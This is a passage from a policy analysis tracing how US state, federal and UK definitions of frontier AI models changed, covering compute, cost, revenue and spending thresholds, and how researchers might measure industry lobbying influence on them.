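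| C | $300 million | 2 × 10^26 | $140 million |
| D | $20 million | 1.2 × 10^26 | $83 million |
| E | $20 million | 5 × 10^25, but performs like a 10^26 model from 2024 | $35 million |

| Version | Test | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, February 2024 | Above 10^26, **or** similar performance | A, C, D, E |
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Above 10^26 **and** compute cost above $100 million | A, C |
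| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | Developer has trained a model above 10^26 | A, B, C, D |
| SB 53, after 16 July 2025 | The same, **and** revenue above $100 million | A, B, C |
| SB 53, September 2025 (now law) | Above 10^26; heavier duties if revenue is **also** above $500 million | A; C and D with lighter duties |
| RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | Above 10^26 **and** compute cost above $100 million, **or** distilled from such a model | A, B, C |
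| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, and Illinois, 2026 | California's tests | A; C and D with lighter duties |

Distillation means training a model on the output of another, usually larger, model. The July 2025 texts covered model B because they applied a large developer's duties to its foundation models generally, although the developer could exclude those that posed no material catastrophic risk.

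### SB 1047: from "or" to "and"

The first definition, in California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), had no cost test. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024" and any model likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so the definition would have covered more models every year.

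The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) lists ten amended versions. The one dated 5 June dropped the performance test and required the compute to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A model now had to pass both tests, so in practice the threshold was whichever was higher:

threshold = max(10^26, $100 million ÷ price per operation)

At Clark's price, $100 million buys 1.44 × 10^26 operations, so the cost test would already have determined which models the bill covered. If the price had halved, the threshold would have doubled to about 2.9 × 10^26. The bill also adjusted the dollar figure for inflation from 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, pointed out that the definition used to get stricter over time and would now get weaker.

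He supported the bill and blamed "industry lobbyists" for the change. The letters only partly support this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis dated 18 June, quotes the California Chamber of Commerce's concerns, on behalf of a coalition of trade associations, about the effect on start-ups. But none of the letters it quotes includes a request for a dollar test, and a year later the Chamber and its allies advised Wiener against using one. Wiener argued that the cost tests exempted most smaller start-ups, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). Companies may therefore have created the pressure for a change, while Wiener chose the dollar test as the response. Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, wrote that models above 10^26 would cost at least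 $100 million anyway, so the sponsors may have thought they were giving up very little.

The bill also had to establish when a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes responsible for it. Legislators changed this limit twice in three months:

- The 5 June version set it at 25% of the original model's compute.
- Later that month the Assembly committee proposed a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations instead. For a model trained with 10^26 this is slightly more than 25%, but for one trained with 10^27 it is only 3%.
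- In August Wiener added a cost floor of $10 million, below which nobody who fine-tuned a model would have any duties.

The 25% rule is the provision most clearly traceable to someone outside the legislature. The blogger who denounced the cost test, who was not a lobbyist for an AI company, wrote that the rule was essentially his own suggestion. Open-source developers had also complained about the clause, so a researcher could easily credit them instead.

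The committee doubted that either limit was right. It cited a leaked and possibly unreliable estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. It also cited OpenAI's advice that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of GPT-4's estimated training data. The original developer would have remained responsible for changes far larger than that.

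According to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the $10 million floor was meant to protect open-source development, and no state agency could change it. At Clark's price, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million, so the floor had no immediate effect. It could have mattered later, because a new state body was to revise the compute limits by January 2027. If that body had cut the fine-tuning limit to 10^25 operations, which cost $7 million, companies that spent less than $10 million would still have been exempt.

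In August Wiener also made the changes that the press linked most closely to a company. He said he had accepted "very reasonable amendments" that addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others, according to Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) likewise reported that he had relied partly on Anthropic's input. His statement is strong evidence that Anthropic influenced the bill, but weak evidence that it influenced the definition, because the changes Zeff describes reduced the state's power over AI developers. The later text of the bill, in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, still combines 10^26 operations with the $100 million cost test that Wiener had added in June.

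Linklaters reports that OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California". That objection is too broad to match to a particular version of the definition.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and its definition was one of his main complaints. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

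The February version would have partly met the first objection because it covered model E, which is cheap but capable. It would still have missed a specialised model with poor general abilities. Wiener removed the coverage of models like E in June, in a version meant to reassure smaller companies, and in September the governor criticised the bill for covering only large models.

Newsom's second objection closely resembles the trade associations' complaint, in their June letter, that the bill regulated AI technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". The associations wanted the bill stopped, and it was, so their preference attainment was complete. But Newsom could have got the same argument from many other sources, including academics.

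Newsom chose Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had argued publicly that the bill would harm innovation, to help lead the group that would propose something better. Li had also founded World Labs, an AI start-up that had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024). It would be better for researchers to record both roles. Coding her only as an academic would count the appointment as independent advice, while coding her only as a founder would count it as putting an industry opponent in charge of designing the next bill.

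### SB 53: revenue replaces cost

Li's group published its report in June 2025. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, Senator Scott Wiener's office later presented SB 53 as enacting the group's recommendations. The bill's 8 July text imposed duties on any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and included a finding that this threshold "captures only highly resourced developers".

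Eight days later, Wiener agreed to add a revenue test of $100 million. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), he did so because the group had called compute an imperfect basis for deciding whom to regulate and because a revenue test would spare smaller start-ups. The analysis adds that Anthropic had "recently referenced" the same threshold in a proposal for transparency rules, which the company published on 7 July.

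Anthropic's proposal is a better explanation than the group's report for why legislators chose revenue. In a passage that opponents later quoted, the report cautioned against "customary developer-level metrics", because small companies can build risky models and a revenue test may catch big firms from other industries that are only trying AI out. Someone following the report would have looked for a second test based on the model. Anthropic's proposal contained the same kind of test as the amendment, with the same figure. It came out nine days before the amendment, and the committee cited it. This evidence is nearly conclusive, but the committee didn't write that it had taken the figure from Anthropic, and $100 million is a round number that SB 1047 had already used for compute costs. Anthropic probably influenced the test, but the figure lasted less than two months.

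The same amendment specified that compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts towards the 10^26 total. That could bring more models under the definition, so this one set of changes both narrowed and broadened it.

Legislators amended the bill again on 5 September. A second analysis with the same title, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) of 11 September, lists 13 ways they had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Several affected its scope. The revenue test rose to $500 million, models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations were no longer covered, and the state's attorney general lost the power to revise the definition. Instead, the Department of Technology would advise the legislature on updates.

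A letter from the Chamber of Commerce and other technology trade groups, quoted in the July analysis, makes it possible to check what opponents had asked for:

| Request in July | Text in September | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Define "frontier" models instead of treating all foundation models alike | "Frontier model" defined as a foundation model above 10^26 | Partly met |
| Don't let the attorney general decide who is covered | Power removed | Met |
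| Base the definition on model risk, not developer size | Revenue test raised to $500 million | Not met |
| Exclude public information, federal operations and immaterial contributions from the harms that count | All three excluded, in qualified form | Met |

The last row is the best evidence that the letter mattered, although it concerns the definition of catastrophic risk, which doesn't decide whom the law covers. An official could easily think of one of these exclusions without help, but all three are less likely to have appeared within two months of a letter listing them unless legislators had used that letter or one like it.

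The revenue test is harder to explain. The trade groups opposed it in a July letter. After legislators raised the threshold to $500 million, the groups wrote again to object that the bill still excluded small developers of dangerous models. They didn't ask for a higher threshold in either letter. The staff explained all 13 changes together, so their explanation can't show who wanted this one. A developer with revenue between $100 million and $500 million had the most obvious reason to ask for the increase, and might have done so in a meeting.

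At least one of the September changes went against a company, contrary to the committee's description. The July amendment put no duties on the start-up behind model D because its revenue was too low, but the final law gives it the lighter duties.

Researchers also have to match each letter with the version of the bill it addresses. Another opponent quoted in the July analysis attacked SB 53's "arbitrary $100,000,000 compute cost threshold", although the 8 July text had no such test. The writer may have been responding to an earlier draft. Anyone who compared this letter only with the final law could easily conclude that legislators had removed the cost test in response.

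### Companies on different sides

Even the trade groups acknowledged that the industry was divided. In their July letter, they warned the legislature about "areas of competing viewpoints in industry" and the danger of giving some companies a competitive advantage.

A revenue test is a good example. The Chamber of Commerce wrote its September letter with TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents large companies such as Google and Meta. The three groups cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as proof that small developers can build models similar to those of large developers. Large companies have a commercial reason to make this argument, since they would bear the compliance costs of a law that exempted their smaller rivals. They may also believe it, as Li's group did.

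Anthropic took the other side in a letter supporting SB 53. It praised the bill for focusing on large companies and exempting smaller ones that "should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens". Anthropic also stood to gain from a law that bound its large competitors. It wrote that it already published a safety framework and detailed reports on its models, and that without a law, companies might cut back on such work to compete.

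Chamber of Progress, another industry group, complained in 2024 that SB 1047 would entrench the largest developers. It argued that the bill's special treatment of models built on existing ones would discourage newcomers from training their own. Start-ups and investors were also divided. The AI company Elicit and the investors Lionheart Ventures and Mythos Ventures registered support for the bill.

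If a researcher gives "industry" a single score for the September 2025 amendment, gains and losses will partly cancel out. In the example, A's developer kept its heavier duties but no longer had any for model B. C's developer moved from heavier duties to lighter ones, and D's from none to some. A researcher would do better to score each type of developer separately and check which of them had lobbied for the change.

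The trade groups' position is also difficult to score because a company could have signed their letter whether it wanted no law or a better one. The groups asked instead for a definition based on a model's capabilities, and suggested that the bill anticipate national or international benchmarks for measuring those capabilities. If officials had to wait for such benchmarks, the law might have covered nobody in the meantime.

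### States copy one another

New York started with its own definition. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's *Beyond FLOPs*, the RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 covered models that met both a 10^26-operation test and a compute cost test of more than $100 million, as well as models distilled from them. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* reports that amendments in March 2026 removed the cost test and the distillation rule and substituted California's language.

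The amendment had mixed effects for companies. Removing the distillation rule excluded model B, but removing the cost test brought in model D and gave its developer new duties. Companies that operate in both states had a reason to want matching laws, and Anthropic had told California that it would prefer federal rules to "a patchwork of state regulations". Legislators and the governor could have wanted matching laws for their own reasons. To credit a company with the amendment, a researcher would need evidence that the company asked for California's wording during the negotiations over the signature.

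Illinois then also adopted California's tests. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A draft federal bill uses the same definition.

Counting these laws separately would exaggerate the companies' success. Suppose one developer persuaded California to use $500 million instead of $100 million. That figure is now in three state laws, so a dataset with one row per law would show three successes, even if the developer never spoke to anyone in New York or Illinois. The later laws are independent evidence only where legislators made a fresh decision. Where they copied, researchers would need to find out who, if anyone, asked them to.

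Illinois adopted California's definition but not all of the concessions California had made to opponents of SB 53. California dropped independent audits from the bill in September, but Illinois requires large developers to hire an auditor from 2028. This difference makes it less likely that companies gave Illinois legislators California's law as a package, although companies may still have asked for the definition.

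States can also copy a version of a law that another state has abandoned. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, Arizona's HB 4098 contains the same compute, cost and distillation tests as New York's RAISE Act had when the governor signed it. If companies did persuade New York to drop the distillation rule, they may have to make the same argument in Arizona.

### The case for a moving definition

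Critics of the state laws now argue more about how the 10^26 threshold should change than about whether it was right in 2024. In August 2026, Michelle Lopes Maldonado of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wrote that no model on the market had passed 10^26 when the federal government first used it. Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025. She cites Epoch AI's projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, although the laws were meant for only a handful. The laws could also miss distilled models and models that use most of their compute to answer questions.

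Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities, in consultation with companies, and update it regularly. Li's group had also recommended that governments be able to change both the thresholds and the metrics. The trade groups agreed in 2025 that the definition should change over time, but they didn't want the attorney general to make the changes.

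Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers at the firm Cravath, share the criticism of compute. They warn that a developer might stop training just below the threshold and release a more error-prone model. But they think a law needs a clear line, because a test with several qualitative parts would leave developers too uncertain. The July 2025 version of SB 53 reflected a similar concern and directed the attorney general to prefer definitions that developers could apply before training and that outsiders could verify. Compute does well on both criteria, whereas nobody can be sure of a model's capabilities before it is trained.

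People who agree that the definition should change over time can still disagree about whether it should cover more developers or stay narrow. SB 1047's first version kept the standard at 2024 performance, so it would have covered more developers as the technology became cheaper. Maldonado wants to keep the category small by comparing models with the current leaders, so a model could drop out just because others had overtaken it. Model E would have met the first definition indefinitely but could stop meeting the second within a year. Both definitions would cover the leading developers, who might prefer the first because it also binds the companies catching up with them.

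Keeping the threshold unchanged is also a choice. If a company asked for 10^27 and California kept 10^26, the preference attainment formula would give the company a score of zero, even though Epoch AI's projection implies that the law would cover many more models by 2030. Counting the models covered at each date would show this increase.

California's annual reviews of the definition will give companies two chances to change the text, first with the Department of Technology, which can only make recommendations, and then with the legislature. If the department publishes the responses it receives along with its recommendations, researchers will be able to tell whether a company's request entered the definition through the department's recommendations or in the legislature. They could not do this for the $500 million test.

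## What US federal and UK consultations show when no binding definition follows

US federal agencies and the UK government have consulted on AI for years without producing a lasting, binding definition of a frontier model. Researchers can read many of the submitted letters but have no final definition to compare them with. Omitting these consultations from a dataset would still be a mistake, because some companies may have wanted there to be no rule.

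An abandoned proposal has no final threshold, so it can't be placed on a scale of powers of ten. Counting the models covered avoids this problem, because having no rule means covering no models. Suppose a draft covers four models. One company wants no rule, and another wants a higher threshold that covers only two. If officials drop the draft, the first company's gain is 4 − 0 = 4. The second company's gain is 2 − 2 = 0, although it may be very happy to have no duties. Neither score shows why officials dropped the draft, and rules are often abandoned because of an election.

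### The federal 10^26 threshold

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was provisional, and the order directed the Commerce Department to set and update the technical conditions for reporting.

A president can issue an executive order without notice and comment. The White House published no draft of the 10^26 threshold and opened no docket on it, so there is nothing to compare with the final text. This is a serious gap because the state laws use the same number, and the EU probably took it from the order for its November 2023 draft. Companies did have access to the White House, and seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to voluntary commitments with it in July 2023. But those commitments applied to models more powerful than the leading ones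 at the time and gave no compute figure. A researcher would need the order's internal drafts to find out who proposed 10^26.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed turning the reporting requirement into a regulation. Developers would have had to report every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations, and owners of very large computing clusters would also have had to report. The department kept the threshold for models but narrowed the definition of a cluster, raising the minimum network speed between its machines from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It made that change before the public could comment on the proposal, so the letters in the docket can't have caused it.

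The Commerce Department never issued a final rule. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Any company that opposed the reporting duty got the outcome it wanted, but the comments are a poor explanation for it. The Republican Party had promised in its July 2024 platform to repeal the order, two months before the department published its proposal, so the claim that the comments stopped the rule fails a hoop test. Companies may have influenced that promise in conversations with the campaign, but the docket wouldn't include those conversations.

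A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department had also used the same threshold in an export rule. The rule restricted exports of the weights (the trained parameters) of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless their developers had published the weights. It was an interim final rule, which takes effect first and invites comments afterwards. Nvidia, the chipmaker, publicly attacked the rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it, two days before companies had to start complying. Nvidia's main concern was the rule's limits on chip exports, so a researcher who coded the rescission as a victory over the definition of an advanced model would misread what the company wanted.

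### The AI Action Plan

In February 2025, the Trump administration asked the public what to put in a national AI Action Plan. It published 10,068 responses in April and the plan in July. Because this was a request for information, respondents had no draft to react to.

For *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of the responses closely: 16 from large technology companies, five from smaller ones, four from venture capital investors, six from industry associations, three from companies outside technology, and 11 from universities, advocacy groups and think tanks. They also used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to sort the whole collection. The model assigned each response a sender type and up to two of six "worldviews", such as "Accelerationist" (build quickly, regulate little), "Safety Advocate" and "Public Interest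 AI". It also discarded 485 responses as unserious, off-topic or too vague.

In the 45 responses, companies mostly wanted American leadership in AI, investment in infrastructure, voluntary standards and a single federal policy that would override state laws. Civil society groups wanted enforceable audits for bias, ways for people to seek redress, and room for states to experiment. Among the companies, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon put speed first, while IBM and Microsoft emphasized trust and documentation more. Anthropic wanted developers to be required to test their models if there was evidence of critical national security risks.

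The split between industry and civil society is much less clear in the full collection. After a few manual corrections, the sorted responses came from these groups:

| Group | Responses | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|
| Big Tech | 16 | Sixteen named companies |
| Small Tech | 249 | Other technology companies and venture capital investors |
| Civil Society | 9,318 | Everyone else, including individuals, governments, trade associations and companies such as PepsiCo |

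The US Chamber of Commerce and the Business Software Alliance therefore count as civil society, although both lobby for companies. Moving the trade associations to the industry group would barely change the civil society average, but it could change the industry average considerably, because technology companies and investors sent only 3% of the sorted responses. Those associations are often the ones that write to governments about definitions.

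The worldview labels are also a rough guide to what a company wants. Carvão and colleagues instructed the model to label a response "National Security Hawk" if it emphasised American leadership in the context of international competition. A company that wanted no compute threshold and a company that wanted a strict one could both get that label by arguing that their approach would help the US beat China. Before choosing Gemini, the researchers compared its labels with those of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The two models agreed on the type of sender about 99% of the time and on worldview about 85% of the time. This suggests the labels are consistent, but two models can also agree because they were given the same instructions and made the same mistake.

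The paper came out in June 2025, a month before the plan, so it describes requests but not results. Some of the requests it reports can be set beside the plan:

| Who | Request | Action Plan, July 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Meta, OpenAI | Have federal policy override state AI laws | Agencies should consider a state's AI rules when they award funding | Partly met |
| IBM, Meta | Support open models | Encourages open-source and open-weight models | Met |
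| Amazon | Remove permitting barriers to energy infrastructure | Faster permits for data centres and energy | Met |
| Anthropic | Require tests if there is evidence of critical national security risks | The government evaluates frontier models, but developers have no duty to test | Partly met |
| Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights | Legally enforceable bias audits | Not included | Not met |
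| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Public notice and comment on the government's use of AI | Not included | Not met |

In this small selection, companies got much more of what they asked for than civil society groups did, but this is weak evidence that their letters changed the plan. The administration had asked for responses under an executive order that already called for removing barriers to American leadership in AI, so it probably agreed with most of the companies before reading their letters. Anthropic's request is better evidence about influence than Amazon's, because Anthropic asked for a testing duty, which went against what the administration had announced, and didn't get it.

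The plan refers to frontier AI but sets no compute threshold for it, and few of the responses that Carvão and colleagues quote discuss one. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz came closest when it objected to "complex compliance regimes based on the math that an engineer uses", which sounds like a complaint about regulating models by their training compute. Google asked the federal government to override state laws that would affect frontier models. Although that request doesn't mention a definition, it is about scope, because a state's threshold has no effect if the state can't apply its law.

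### Evidence in comments on AI

Even without a final rule, researchers can test one part of the theory that firms capture AI policy. Some scholars argue that companies overwhelm officials with technical information that nobody else can match. If so, company comments should contain more technical information than other comments.

Tran and colleagues tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026). They searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, for AI-related notices and kept 40 dockets from ten agencies. These had received 13,698 comments, including 146 that weren't public and that they had to request under freedom of information law. After the researchers dropped comments shorter than two pages, copies from mass campaigns, and files they couldn't read as text, 2,664 comments remained.

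Gemini 2.5 Flash then extracted the sources each comment cited. On hand-annotated documents, its F1 scores for the citations themselves ranged from 0.81 to 0.86, which is good but means it missed some citations and invented or garbled others. A regression compared how many citations each type of commenter made, adjusting for comment length and for some organisations and dockets having more citations than others.

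| Commenter | Citations relative to business | Expected citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Businesses | 1 | 4.0 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society groups | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Universities | 2.40 | 9.6 |

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. A company can therefore send a fairly informal letter and leave the legal argument to its trade association. Measuring only the company's letter would underestimate the evidence submitted on its behalf.

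Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the theory of information capture. This is a fair reading of the citation counts, but the comparison omits two things that matter to the theory.

The first is length. Wendy Wagner, the law professor who proposed the idea of information capture, was concerned about the volume of material that well-resourced participants send, and comparing comments at equal length leaves that out. In the regression, doubling a comment's length multiplies its expected citations by about 2.4. Universities are expected to cite about 2.4 times as many sources as businesses at the same length, so a business comment twice as long as a university's would be expected to cite about as many. Businesses also sent 709 of the analysed comments, more than any other group.

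Citation counts also miss information that has no source to cite. A developer may tell officials that generating artificial data took 40% of the compute for its latest model. That figure would be very useful to officials writing a rule for counting compute, and only the developer knows it, but it wouldn't raise the citation count. A professor who cites 12 articles on scaling may give officials less information that they couldn't find elsewhere.

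The study also found that 38 commenters accounted for 55% of all self-citations, including ten businesses, nine universities and 13 civil society groups. Officials who want to know whether several letters rest on independent evidence would do better to check each letter for self-citations than to assume that only companies promote their own research.

None of this shows whether a comment changed any text. Tran and colleagues write that they had no outcome to test influence against, because many of the dockets haven't led to regulation. They also kept only dockets that produced a government response, such as guidance or a report. That rule makes sense for a study of evidence that agencies took seriously, but it would make a study of influence miss proposals that an agency quietly dropped, which may include the opponents' biggest successes.

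### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could still give the US a binding federal definition. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026), they wanted input from industry, researchers and the public before introducing a bill. The draft also covered areas such as workforce development and cybersecurity, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains, but its rules for frontier models mattered most to many developers. Seven weeks later, the two representatives and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act.

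The definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) repeat the states' test for a frontier model: more than 10^26 operations, including later modifications by the developer. The bill then sorts developers of such models into tiers by what they and their affiliates earned and spent over the previous 36 months:

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
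| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a published safety framework and a yearly audit |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also continuing assessment by a licensed independent organisation |

The federal bill's spending test would change which companies have the heavier duties. A start-up that earned $60 million in three years and spent $2 billion on AI would be a large developer under the bill, even though its annual revenue is far below California's $500 million threshold. A bank that earned $50 billion and spent $300 million training a single model above 10^26 operations would be a large developer under California's test but not under the federal bill. The spending test therefore avoids one problem that Fei-Fei Li's group in California identified in revenue tests.

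The bill makes it easier to narrow its scope later than to widen it. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The official would have to review at least every two years whether an increase was warranted. If better algorithms made models trained with 10^25 operations dangerous, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

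This restriction would limit what each side could win. Suppose the Under Secretary proposed raising the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^27. Campaigners could at best keep it at 10^26, whereas a developer could get it raised tenfold or more. If it stayed at 10^26, a researcher who measured from the proposal instead of the existing law would record a victory for the campaigners.

Comparing the June draft with the July bill could show whether the restriction that thresholds move only upwards was there from the start. If the sponsors added it later, the letters they received in the seven weeks between the two texts might show who wanted it. But as with the state bills, a researcher may have two dated texts and no submissions. If the bill became law, changes to the thresholds would go through notice and comment, which would finally produce a federal docket on the definition of a frontier model.

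The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers regarding audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the bill would block. In March 2025, Google, Meta and OpenAI had asked for federal rules to override state laws, but so had venture capital firms and several trade associations.

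LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees the same day, and it lists no vote. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, was pressing for a committee to amend it and vote on it in September. After an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, he also wanted to add language on containing models, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. For now, federal testing of frontier models before release takes place under a voluntary framework.

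### The UK white paper and the government's reply

The UK started with a much broader definition. Its March 2023 white paper described AI by two characteristics. "Adaptivity" means that a system works from patterns it learned in training, often in ways its developers can't easily explain. "Autonomy" means that it can make some decisions without a person's express instruction or continuing control. A chatbot fits this description, and a simple program that sorts job applications may fit it too. The government didn't need a precise definition because it wasn't proposing new duties for AI developers. Existing regulators, such as those for medicines and financial services, would apply general principles in their own fields.

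The consultation closed in June 2023 and drew about 400 written responses. Among other questions, the government asked whether measuring compute could be a useful tool for governing foundation models, several months before Biden's order.

In its February 2024 consultation response, the UK government kept its general description of AI and added a category of "highly capable general-purpose AI". This covers foundation models that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models at the time. The government expected to need binding requirements for developers of such models eventually, but it wasn't ready to legislate. It suggested that a future threshold could combine training compute with capability tests.

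The government's definition of the new category resembles language that companies had already published. In May 2023, while the consultation was open, Microsoft proposed that governments license "highly capable" foundation models. In July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum and defined the models it would cover. Both the Forum's definition and the government's contain the phrase "can perform a wide variety of tasks", and both compare a model with the most advanced ones.

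| | Microsoft, May 2023 | Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | UK reply, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | "Highly capable" foundation models | Large models that exceed the most advanced existing ones | Foundation models that match or exceed the most advanced ones |
| What follows | A licence | Voluntary research and sharing of good practice | Possible binding duties later |

The Forum published its definition a month after the consultation closed, so a text-reuse search of the consultation responses alone could miss the shared phrase. The British government used almost the same definition of "frontier AI" in October 2023, before its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the wording in the reply probably comes from the October definition.

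This makes it likely that the government's wording was connected to the companies', but the government did not necessarily copy it from the Forum. In early July 2023, academics and company employees had published a paper on regulating frontier AI that also described it as highly capable foundation models. The Forum and the government may both have drawn on that paper. Dated drafts of the October definition, or testimony from the officials who wrote it, could show where the wording came from.

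The government also changed the definition, and that change matters more than the shared words. The Forum's definition covers only models that exceed the most advanced existing ones, so read literally, it excludes every model already on the market, including those of the Forum's four founders. The government added "match", which brings in the current leaders. If it did start from the companies' definition, it broadened the category. The reply was milder than Microsoft's proposal because it attached no licence or other requirement to the category.

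Researchers can't do the same comparison for the consultation as a whole, because the government published only a summary of the responses, arranged by question, and not the letters themselves. Such a summary may report that many respondents supported an idea or that some had doubts, but readers usually can't tell whether the doubts came from companies such as Google and Microsoft or from doctoral students. If a company gave a qualified answer about compute, for example that it would do for now but not for long, the summary can reduce this to support or opposition. Unsuccessful requests are the hardest to recover, because officials have little reason to describe in detail what they decided not to do.

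The submissions that companies post themselves are a selective sample, since a company is unlikely to publish a request that would embarrass it. Researchers could ask the government for the rest under the Freedom of Information Act, as Tran and colleagues did for comments missing from American dockets. Answers to the question about compute would be the most useful, along with the names of the organisations that gave them.

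The Labour Party won the July 2024 general election after pledging binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. In that month's King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, the new government said only that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. Press reports in early 2025 attributed the delay in legislating partly to ministers' wish to stay in line with the Trump administration. In December 2026, the UK still had no statutory definition of these models.

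A company that opposed a British law has therefore had what it wanted for more than two years. But the delay also suited a government that wanted investment and good relations with Washington, and it may have suited officials who thought the technology was changing too fast to define. To work out how much each of these reasons mattered, a researcher would need the unpublished drafts of the bill, if they exist, and the advice ministers received each time they postponed it.

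## How much influence bypasses written submissions?

A company may prefer to make its most important requests in person, because rivals and journalists can read a published letter. A developer may not want to explain to either why a law should exclude its next model. If companies save these requests for meetings, the studies showing that officials ignore most letters leave out the requests that matter most. People who think firms influence the definitions often cite meetings and lobbying budgets, but these don't show what officials did afterwards.

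How much private meetings matter depends on whether companies make the same requests in them as in their letters. If a lobbyist repeats her letter in the meeting, researchers who read only the letter still know what she requested, though they may credit the letter for a change the meeting produced. If she asks for lighter paperwork in the letter and a higher threshold in the meeting, they miss the second request. Researchers could test for this by obtaining the notes of, say, 20 meetings and counting how many of the requests also appear in the same companies' letters.

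### What each record contains

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EU Transparency Register | Each organisation's yearly spending, staff and goals | How much went on any one law, and what the organisation asked for |
| EU meeting lists | Date, participants and topic of meetings with senior Commission officials and MEPs | Most of the content, informal conversations, and meetings with national governments |
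| German lobby register | Spending, staff, and position papers with their dates and recipients | What companies said in meetings, and how ministries responded |
| US quarterly lobbying reports | Spending, issues, and which agencies or houses of Congress lobbyists contacted | The officials' names, the requests, and the names of executives who lobby only occasionally |
| UK ministerial meeting lists | Date, organisation and a few words on the purpose | The content, and most meetings with the officials who draft policy |
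| Freedom-of-information requests | Emails, notes and drafts, if the government releases them | Conversations nobody wrote down, and exempt records |

Suresh and colleagues wrote in 2023 that organisations provide most of the information in the EU register voluntarily and with little oversight, and that it is hard to find out from it which laws or MEPs they are targeting.

The German register is much more useful because it publishes the papers themselves. Microsoft's entry (Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026) lists nine papers on the AI Act, sent between December 2024 and March 2026. All nine went to federal ministries, and only one also went to members of parliament. Microsoft sent one of the nine, on the general-purpose AI guidelines, after the Commission's consultation had closed, so a study of the consultation responses would have missed it.

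But the entry describes Microsoft's talks with ministries and members of parliament only in general terms. It lists spending of just over €1.66 million for the year to June 2025 and lobbying work equal to 0.93 of a full-time job, spread over eight named people. One of them is Brad Smith, the president of the whole company, and an hour-long meeting between him and a minister would barely change either figure.

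Freedom-of-information requests can fill some of these gaps, but slowly. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy, had a backlog of 144 requests in the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, according to its *Office of the National Cyber Director Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026).

### What the spending figures count

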